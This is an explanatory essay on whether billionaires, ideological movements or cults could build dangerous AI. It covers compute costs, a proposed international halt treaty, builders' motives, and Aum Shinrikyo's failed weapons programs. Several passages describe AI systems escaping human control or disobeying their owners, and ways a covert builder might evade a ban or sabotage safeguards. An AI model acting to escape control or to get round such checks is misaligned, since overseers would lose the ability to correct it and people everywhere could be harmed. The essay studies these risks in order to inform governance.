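# Could a Billionaire, an Ideological Movement or a Cult Build Dangerous AI?

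## What would a private person or group need in order to build a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is about as capable as the best systems of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all such systems. A private builder is a person or group, such as a billionaire, an ideological movement or a cult, that sets out to create an advanced AI system and is neither a state nor an established AI company. Several groups of researchers have proposed a halt agreement, an international treaty that would forbid anyone to train AI systems beyond a set level of capability or computing power. Whether a private builder could succeed matters most for this proposal, because states and large firms might obey the treaty while one unrestrained builder carried on.

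### Making a frontier model

Engineers build a modern AI model by setting up a large network of simple processing units and letting a computer adjust the strength of the connections between them until the network performs well on examples. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The weights of the largest open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so they fit on an ordinary portable drive.

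The adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. Because data centers hold many kinds of chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026.

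Running that many chips takes a large power supply. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that one H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home. The biggest data centers now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one that size takes about two years to build.

Once developers have the hardware, they work through several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in order. They first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter it. They also choose their algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the rules by which training changes the weights. Good algorithms can greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

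Developers cannot calculate in advance which mixture of data and design will work best at full scale, so they first test many of them at smaller scales. These tests use most of the research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 percent. These estimates depend on assumed chip prices and efficiencies, but the gap between final runs and other research computing is too large for errors in those assumptions to explain. A builder who budgets only for the final run would therefore leave out most of the cost.

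The large training run, known as pre-training, comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers then make it useful through post-training. They train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Finally, they connect it to tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out tasks as an agent. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

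### The list of needs

A private builder who wanted to go through all this from the start would need the following.

- Money, since it pays for nearly everything else. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, by Epoch AI's account.
- Chips and power, either in a data center of the builder's own or rented from someone else's.
- Skilled people. Worldwide, those able to contribute to frontier research probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.
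- Know-how. Published papers hold part of it. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, the kind of skill people learn by practice and from colleagues because written instructions do not convey it.
- Time, for construction, for experiments and for the run.
- Secrecy, if a ban is in force.

These needs can partly substitute for one another. Know-how saves money because a builder who already knows which ideas work can skip the experiments that found them. Denain and Wu therefore suggest that a follower might reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost, but their own figures support this only weakly. MiniMax put a larger share of its computing into final training runs, as expected of a company that learns from the leaders, but Z.ai's share looked similar to OpenAI's.

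Lost time is harder to make up. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a project that took three years to reach today's frontier would be well behind by then. Running a small cluster for years wouldn't help either. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish ahead.

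### Two senses of "dangerous"

An AI system can be dangerous because its owner uses it to cause mass harm, say by designing a pathogen or attacking the computer networks that hospitals and power grids depend on, or because its owner cannot control it. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate risks, which they call malicious use and loss of control. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

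Loss of control needs no malice. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more by an automatic process, and nobody can read off from them why a model acted as it did, or reach in and give it a chosen goal. A philanthropist who hopes to cure cancer could therefore end up with an uncontrollable system as easily as a sect that longs for the end of the world. (The sect might also want one. For a group that seeks general destruction, losing control could be the plan.)

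Barnett uses an even broader definition. He counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do such harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another system that does, or if someone could modify it into either. By that definition, an otherwise harmless model that is good at AI research would qualify.

Nobody knows how capable a system must be before any of this applies. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in the relevant skills. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for such scenarios as weak. It attributed this to immature testing and explicitly warned against reading it as a sign of low risk. Before training a model, developers cannot confidently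 predict what it will be able to do. Scher compares the situation to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not how far away it is.

### What a halt agreement would forbid

The most detailed proposal for halting the development of superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Scher and Barnett work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text, article by article. Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The institute's researchers believe that developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and they argue that even the 10 percent chance of human extinction that many experts accept would justify a halt. According to the conference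 version of the paper, tens of thousands of people outside the institute signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

Their draft imagines a coalition under American and Chinese leadership, with these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
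| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Only with advance notice and the approval of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping AI chips together or in one network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues' proposal has the lowest of the four training ceilings listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), at a tenth of the next lowest and a thousandth of the two highest. They chose it because nobody knows where the danger begins and because setting the limit too high could be fatal. They would rather limit capability itself, but they use computing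 power as a substitute because inspectors can measure it beforehand.

The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, where training is forbidden. This assumes they run at half their top speed in a fast low-precision format. A hundred thousand H100s at the same rate would reach 10^24 in under three hours. Very few individuals own even sixteen. A still lower limit was considered, but small clusters are expected to be very hard to find.

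The draft's controls on research are its most contentious part. They cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the sixteen chips that the draft lets anyone keep could train it in a week. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor that run from 3 to 60, and at 60 the limits would be out of date almost as soon as the parties signed. *International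 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that a cap on computing power would not by itself pause development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

Most treaties survive a few violations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence, however, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because a single uncontrollable system would threaten people everywhere. In their draft agreement, they therefore presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

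The authors argue that the rest of the world may not be able to defend itself against a single violator's AI, although it can against most dangerous technologies. They say that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to use than to defend against, and that defences may arrive too late even where they are possible. This is persuasive for superintelligence, which they define as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but less so for weaker systems. A private builder whose model helped to make a pathogen might cause a terrible disaster, but the authors think humanity would probably survive such misuse. How much a single violator matters therefore depends on what that violator could build.

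The natural time to stop a private frontier AI project is during training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and once it exists, nobody can reliably prove that every copy of its weights has been deleted.

### In the open, or under a ban

No halt agreement exists. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither step limits training, so a private builder today can order chips, rent a data center, advertise for staff and announce the project to the press. The difficulty is competing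 with other developers for chips and staff while the frontier keeps advancing.

Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the same purchases would be evidence of a crime. The builder would have to obtain chips outside the monitored supply, hide their power consumption, and recruit from a small profession whose members the authorities would be watching. But if the halt worked, catching up would be easier, because a hidden project could work slowly toward a fixed target instead of one that grows fivefold a year. It would also start with whatever people had published before the ban, including the open-weight models already on private computers. Scher and colleagues accept that they could not stop people from running those models, and aim only to prevent large-scale retraining.

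### The billionaire, the movement and the cult

The three kinds of private builder start with different parts of the list. A billionaire has money and, when working openly, nearly everything that money can buy. Suppliers are willing to do business, and the billionaire can decide to go ahead without persuading a board. But employees who came for a salary and can earn one elsewhere have no reason to stay quiet, or to stay at all, once the work becomes illegal or frightening.

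An ideological movement has people who care about the goal, and some of them may already work in the field. It usually has little money of its own and no one who can give orders, and a movement that recruits in public would struggle to keep a secret. A rich sympathiser could provide the money, so the categories of billionaire and movement can overlap.

A cult's obedient members may hand over their savings, work without pay and keep secrets from outsiders, all of which would be valuable under a ban. But cults and other small movements whose aims most of society rejects can draw experts only from people willing to join, and a leader whom nobody dares to contradict is a poor judge of failed experiments. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both money and devoted members, yet it mostly failed in the 1990s when it spent heavily on weapons of mass destruction.

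## Who might want to build one despite the danger?

Money, chips and skilled staff only matter once someone who can get them decides to build a dangerous AI. Most people who might do so don't want to hurt anyone. Some think the danger is exaggerated, some think a rival will build the system anyway, and some would be glad to see machines take over from humanity. A few people want destruction, and a few might want to rule.

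### People who think the danger is exaggerated

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known case for this view in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that the fear of a murderous AI is a category error. Living things fight to survive because they evolved to, but an AI is mathematics and code that people own and run, so it has no more reason to turn on them than a toaster has. He expects AI to bring faster science, better medicine and higher wages. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, he adds that people will die if AI is slowed down, and he compares those deaths to murder.

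The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with almost any open-ended goal, even calculating the digits of pi, would have a use for more resources and a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. Researchers still disagree about whether training produces systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly. So an intelligent and careful person can believe the danger isn't real, and better evidence might change their mind.

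Someone could also accept that the danger is real and still think the gamble is worth taking. A 75-year-old American man can expect to live about eleven more years. Suppose he believes that a superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and would otherwise give him forty more years. With the superintelligence, he would live another 36 years on average, more than three times as long. The gamble looks much worse to someone who already has decades left, or who counts the generations that would never be born.

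People in this group would probably be the least inclined to defy a ban. They expect to sell AI or share its benefits with the public, and a project that did either couldn't stay secret for long. Those who own companies would also risk losing them. Lobbying against the treaty, or moving to a country outside it, would make more sense.

### People who expect a rival to get there first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic defends its work as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-minded developers should be at the frontier. Musk set up another company,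 xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

This reasoning assumes that somebody will build the system anyway and that the person making the argument would handle it better. The first assumption partly makes itself true, since every new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The second can't be true of everyone who believes it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk fell out with OpenAI before starting xAI, so at least some of them have misjudged who is safest.

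A halt agreement that people trusted would remove the reason to race. But a builder who suspected others of cheating could hide a project and sincerely regard it as a precaution. Inspections under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also reassure potential builders that nobody else was ahead.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some thinkers hold that AI systems will, or should, replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Critics call this view successionism.

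Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity but not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps: no single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He suggests that people could regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

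Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen. A person could believe that and still want to delay it for as long as possible. A halt agreement would also change the first of these steps by giving the world a common decision on this one question.

Daniel Faggella, a successionist who founded the AI research firm Emerj, cares which machines take over. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He doubts that companies racing one another will produce one, so although he wants a successor, he has called for international coordination to slow the companies down.

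Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants to speed up technological progress. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start it in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and an anonymous co-author argue that physics favours civilizations that capture and use ever more energy, and that people should help this process along. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life. Verdon also runs Extropic, a company that designs a new kind of computer chip.

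Warnings about loss of control carry little weight with someone who sincerely holds this view, because they may hope for the outcome that others fear. The movement also has wealthy admirers. Andreessen, whose firm manages tens of billions of dollars, listed Verdon's pseudonym among the "patron saints" in his manifesto, although Andreessen expects AI to serve people rather than replace them.

### People who want destruction

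In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They include any extremist violence by individuals or non-state groups that might lead, intentionally or not, to human extinction or a global collapse of civilization.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that, among about eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want everyone dead. Severe depression, delusions or a private belief system could all lead a person to want this. But one person would find it much harder than a group to carry out, and a group's members need a shared motive. People sometimes join terrorist groups out of family loyalty, for love or for excitement. Those motives give them little reason to end the world, so the group needs an ideology that calls for it. Few ideologies do, though Kallenborn and Ackerman find three that might.

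- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo held a version of it, and so did the American UFO religion Heaven's Gate. Most such believers wait for God or aliens to do the destroying. The dangerous ones think that they must do it themselves.
- Extreme environmentalism holds that humanity, or at least civilization, must go so that other species can flourish. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a virus that would kill only human beings. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber, would have settled for the end of industrial civilization.
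- Strong negative utilitarianism makes the reduction of suffering the only aim of morality. Since the dead don't suffer, this could justify ending all human life, as the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 when he imagined a "benevolent world-exploder". No known group has explicitly adopted the idea.

A group's aims also limit its methods. RISE, a small radical group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it needed the planet to stay habitable. For the same reason, an uncontrollable superintelligence would suit most of these groups badly. The utopians usually want a chosen few to survive, and an AI that stripped the planet of resources would destroy the forests along with the people. A negative utilitarian might accept that, but would have to be sure the AI would not create new suffering.

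Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could bring about such a catastrophe. An existential attack causes it directly, for example with an engineered pathogen, or indirectly, by tricking nuclear states into war. This requires far more scientific skill and resources than a typical terrorist group has. An existential spoiler sabotages something that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid or the safeguards on a superintelligence. This might require only explosives or a sympathetic insider, but it works only if a catastrophe is already on its way. Systemic harm is accidental. For example, a government might hastily remove the safeguards from a superintelligence to hunt down the people behind a major attack.

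They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", because each route needs either extraordinary ability or a rare combination of circumstances. They offer this as a preliminary assessment. There is no direct evidence to test it against, because a successful attempt would leave no survivors to study it.

They are deliberately uncertain about superintelligence. They put the immediate risk at zero in 2023, because nobody had built one. If a superintelligence required a massive data center and rare programming skill, terrorists would struggle to get one, and a radicalized employee with access would be a bigger worry. If it required only a laptop and a connection to the cloud, many more people could get one. They expect safety standards to help little, because terrorists would ignore them. *Determining the True Extent of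 Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, adds that other people might lower the barriers by making the necessary breakthroughs for benign purposes.

At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs now use over a hundred times as much computing as those of mid-2023, which puts them even further out of a terrorist group's reach. But companies have since released the weights of models more capable than the best of 2023, and the best current models can carry out long tasks on their own. A group that only wants to use or alter somebody else's system is therefore much better placed than it was when Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so their zero still stands for that weapon, but it is now less reassuring.

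They also mention a motive that fits a rich individual better than a sect. Someone who wanted to rule the world, perhaps "an erratic tech billionaire", might release a superintelligence believing it shared his ideology. He would want the machine to obey him and would have every reason to avoid extinction, but the machine may not obey.

### What fringe groups have actually done

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, registered a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its founding documents, which the journalist Mark Harris described in *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), stated the aim of realizing and worshipping a godhead based on AI, and included plans to fund research toward building it. Levandowski had both technical skill and money, including about $120 million that Google had paid him.

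The church never held regular services, and there is no sign that it trained a model. Levandowski dissolved it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization. Even on generous assumptions, that money would have bought fewer than eight of the sixteen H100 chips that the draft treaty would let anyone keep. He announced a revival of the church in 2023 and claimed a couple of thousand followers.

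The Zizians are a much more violent group with the opposite attitude to AI. They came out of the rationalist community, a network strongest around San Francisco whose members study clear thinking and often worry about AI. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) describes them as young, very bright computer scientists who seem to share radical views on AI, gender, animal rights and eating meat. They feared AI as a threat to living things, and some accused AI safety organizations of ignoring animals. No report suggests they tried to build an advanced system. Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities call their leader, rejects the name "Zizians" and denies through her lawyers that she and her friends formed a cult.

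The group has been linked to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. A couple were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. A border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

The courts have not yet settled who was responsible. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, the Pennsylvania couple, which she denies. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers question the official account of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). A hearing in the case on September 28 was the first in more than a year, and the two sides were still sharing evidence (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). A trial over the earlier attack on the landlord is due to begin in January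 2027. The charges reported against LaSota concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstruction, and she will represent herself in a federal gun case (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

The Zizians attracted talented people. The member who died in Vermont had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a quantitative trader, a background close to what AI companies look for. But the group never turned them into a working organization. It bought an old tugboat, failed to maintain it and abandoned it, and several members lived in trailers and box trucks. Neither the rich engineer's church nor the Zizians came close to a serious AI project, though two cases can't establish what every fringe group would do.

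### The unilateralist's curse

A sensible person could also start a dangerous project through an error of judgment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do good. A harmful action goes ahead if even one person overrates it badly enough, which is more likely in a larger group.

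If *n* builders can act, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 builders with a 5 percent chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 builders, 5% each, independent errors | 64% |
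| 5 builders, 5% each, independent errors | 23% |
| 20 builders, 5% each on average, partly shared errors | 26% |
| 19 builders at 1% and one enthusiast at 80% | 83% |

The formula treats the builders' errors as independent, but they would be correlated, because potential builders read the same papers, hire from the same small profession and see the same test results. Suppose the evidence is misleadingly reassuring one time in ten, and each builder has a 41 percent chance of being fooled when it is and a 1 percent chance otherwise. Each builder's average chance of being fooled is still 5 percent, but the chance that anybody proceeds drops to about 26 percent. When the evidence is misleading, though, about eight of the 20 would go ahead. Competition could make this worse, because one builder's decision to start gives a reason to start to everyone who was only waiting for a rival to move.

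The total is higher when the builders differ. In the last row, the average chance of error is still about 5 percent, but one enthusiast raises the total to 83 percent. This case is probably more realistic than one with 20 equally cautious people, since those who look into building a superintelligence are likely to be already unusually confident about it.

Twenty is a guess, and may be too many for a frontier project that costs billions of dollars. It would be too few if costs fell, or if people could reconsider every year. Those who decide to build may also fail. If each builder had only a one in ten chance of finishing, and the errors were independent, the 64 percent would fall to about 10 percent. The exact percentage is unreliable, so the formula is most useful as a warning that a group can be unsafe even when each member has good judgment.

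Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence and defer more to the group before acting alone. A halt agreement would impose something similar by law. That could restrain an optimist who is honestly mistaken. It would be less effective against a successionist, who disagrees about what counts as harm, and it would not persuade someone who wants the harm to happen.

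### Which motives come with money and staff

The first two motives have by far the best record of attracting both money and skilled people. Investors will pay for a project that promises profits and cures, and the fear that someone worse will get there first has already helped to launch several of the leading AI companies. That fear also draws in skilled people who worry about AI, because they can see joining a project as a way to reduce the danger. An optimistic billionaire could offer staff a salary, a public mission and a clear conscience, at least while the work remained legal.

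Some people with money and expertise are close to successionism, but it is harder to win support for, because recruits have to accept that humanity may lose its place and investors have to fund that outcome. A builder with this aim, or a would-be ruler, would do better to talk about medicine and growth, and could hire people who did not share the aim. Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about shared ideology is weaker here than for a bomb plot, because hundreds of employees can help train a model without knowing what its owner intends to do with it.

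A group that openly wanted destruction would have the smallest pool of recruits and would alarm its suppliers. It would have an advantage only under a ban, when ordinary employees have reason to leave and fanatics may stay. Even then, a wealthy person who has become convinced that others are breaking the ban is probably more likely than such a group to break it.

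## What did Aum Shinrikyo's money and devotion achieve?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted mass destruction, and for several years in the 1990s they had money, trained scientists and very little interference from the police. They tried to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons killed a little over twenty people. The biological weapons have no known human victims, and the group's nuclear work went no further than buying land and asking about prices.

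*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed account of the weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former members, some of them on death row in Tokyo, between 2008 and 2012. The head of the biological program refused to talk to them. Those who did talk were recalling events from fifteen or twenty years before, so some of the quantities they gave are rough.

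### Members, scientists and money

Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The next year a popular magazine about the paranormal printed a photograph in which he seemed to float in the air, and many people came to him hoping to learn how. In 1987 he changed the group's name to Aum Shinrikyo and his own to Shoko Asahara. It had about 1,300 followers then, about 4,000 at the end of 1989, and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Tens of thousands more joined in Russia. Only a minority became monks and nuns, who cut off their families and gave the group everything they owned.

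Asahara lectured at universities, where he attracted several of his future weapons makers. Hideo Murai had studied physics and done research at a steel company. Seiichi Endo was a graduate student studying viruses, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who was older, came from the construction industry and handled purchasing. Aum eventually organized itself like a government, with Asahara's senior followers as ministers. Murai's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members.

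Estimates of the group's wealth differ by a factor of three or more. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put its assets at more than $1 billion, based on a Japanese government estimate of over 100 billion yen. Japanese officials also listed 16 properties, a large helicopter, boats, gold bars and cash. A glossary published with Bleek's study gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion, but no basis for either figure.

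Aum couldn't have spent all of this on weapons, since some of it was land and buildings. In 1990 an election campaign that cost about $7 million put its finances in serious difficulty for a while, so it can't have had anything like a billion dollars in cash then.

Much of the money came from members' savings and homes. Aum also sold members bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20 and charged them $10,000 a month to use headgear that was supposed to match their brain waves to his. One community paid the group $9.2 million to leave. Aum's companies sold computers, noodles and boxed lunches, and ran a fitness club, a telephone dating service and a babysitting firm. Japanese newspapers, citing the police, reported that Aum paid more than $400 million to foreign companies over three years, but about $300 million went to a Taiwanese supplier of computers and parts. Most of the $400 million was probably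 spent on ordinary trade, not weapons.

### Murder and a lost election

The killing began before the weapons programs. In September 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during religious training. Aum was about to apply for legal status as a religion, which would bring tax advantages and some protection from the state, so Asahara's inner circle secretly burned the body. A few months later, when a friend of the dead man decided to leave Aum, they strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill a sinner to save him from a worse rebirth.

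Each crime made it harder for the participants to leave, because any of them could expose the others. Nakagawa became depressed after helping to kill the Sakamotos. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night. Two decades later, Danzig's team asked him whether this had worked, and he said it had built up his trust in Asahara.

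In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament. He had decided in advance that failing to take control of Japan by election would be a sign to go ahead with destruction. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and all 25 candidates lost. One of Sakamoto's killers ran off with $1.5 million. Many monks and nuns who had left the compounds to campaign went back to their old lives.

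Asahara blamed a conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews and concluded that the public was not worth saving. He then told four senior followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, one of the most powerful poisons known.

### Biological weapons

Endo ran the biological program. He feared that the police could trace a purchased sample, so in the spring of 1990 he collected soil from a river basin in northern Japan, hoping it contained the right bacterium. Over the next few months the group filled its homemade tanks about fifty times.

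Danzig and colleagues calculate that this would have produced about 450 metric tons of liquid, nearly all of it the broth in which bacteria grow. The calculation depends on Nakagawa's memory of the tanks and the number of batches. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, suggests some skepticism because that much liquid would fill dozens of large trucks.

Members sprayed the liquid from trucks 20 to 40 times, near places including two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member slipped into a tank and almost drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The most likely explanation is that Aum never had the right bacterium, or never separated it from everything else in the soil.

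During the attacks, Asahara invited his followers to a seminar on a distant island, where they could escape the coming disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many became monks or nuns. The weapon had failed completely, but Aum had gained some of its most committed members, so its leaders had less reason to feel discouraged.

The program stopped that autumn after a scare with the police, and started again in 1992 with anthrax. This time Endo obtained a vaccine strain, a harmless form used to protect livestock. Danzig and colleagues suspect it came from a contact at his old university, though they stress that the evidence is only suggestive. A later analysis of material from one of the attacks showed that Endo had not genetically engineered the strain to make it deadly, although other members believed he had.

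Aum began mass production anyway, without checking that it had a working weapon. Bleek puts the output at 10 to 20 metric tons of slurry. The chronology by Danzig and colleagues implies more, about 20 tons in Tokyo and another 10 to 20 near Mount Fuji. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed it from the roof of their Tokyo building and from trucks. Some birds and pets reportedly died, though possibly from another cause. No one is known to have fallen ill, even among members who had breathed the material in.

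Aum later returned to botulinum and used it against a rival religious leader, a hostile lawyer and a subway station, again without effect. Asahara suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons so that groups like his would waste time on them.

### Chemical weapons

Tsuchiya made much faster progress. In the summer of 1993, within about a month of setting up his equipment, he produced 10 to 20 grams of sarin, a nerve agent German chemists had discovered in the 1930s. He says Murai told him the sarin was for learning to detect gas attacks on the group.

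After this first small batch, Murai ordered about 70 tons. Tsuchiya was reluctant. No laboratory could have produced that much, so Aum built a factory in its compound near Mount Fuji. About 100 members worked on it. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million, which is about 3 percent of the Senate staff's figure for Aum's wealth, or 10 percent of the lowest estimate. Lack of money doesn't explain what happened next.

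The factory never produced sarin. The Senate subcommittee's staff thought in 1995 that it had made 30 kilograms, and Danzig's team credited it with a small amount in their first edition. After more interviews, the team concluded that all the sarin had come from laboratories. Nakagawa blamed the two men in charge, who had never managed such a project and tried to run a laboratory procedure at factory scale. The builders hurried and left bad welds, and corrosive chemicals leaked onto the floor. Aum tried and failed to hire a Russian engineer who had worked on sarin production. It shut the factory down in December 1994, after a serious accident that summer.

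By the end of 1993, Tsuchiya had made about three kilograms of sarin in the laboratory, enough to kill. Aum's first two attacks with it, late that year, targeted the leader of a rival Buddhist movement, and both failed. In the second, the truck carrying the sarin caught fire, as one of its builders had warned Murai it would, and the driver was badly poisoned.

From the group's point of view, Aum's most successful attack was probably the one in June 1994 on three judges in Matsumoto who were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. The judges survived, but the Senate subcommittee's staff found that the court had still not issued its ruling more than a year later.

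Japan's Ministry of Justice records that Aum members murdered a man with the nerve agent VX in December 1994, so Bleek isn't quite right to say that the group's attempts to assassinate people with chemicals other than sarin always failed.

On January 1, 1995, the press reported that investigators had found traces of sarin compounds near Aum's premises. The group destroyed its stock, including about 20 liters of sarin. In March its leaders learned that a police raid was coming and hurriedly had a new, much less pure batch made. On the morning of March 20, five members carried it onto Tokyo subway trains in plastic bags, which they pierced with umbrellas. The attack killed 13 people, by Danzig and colleagues' count. The usual figure of more than 6,000 injured mostly reflects people who sought compensation, and the number with serious physical injuries was probably in the hundreds.

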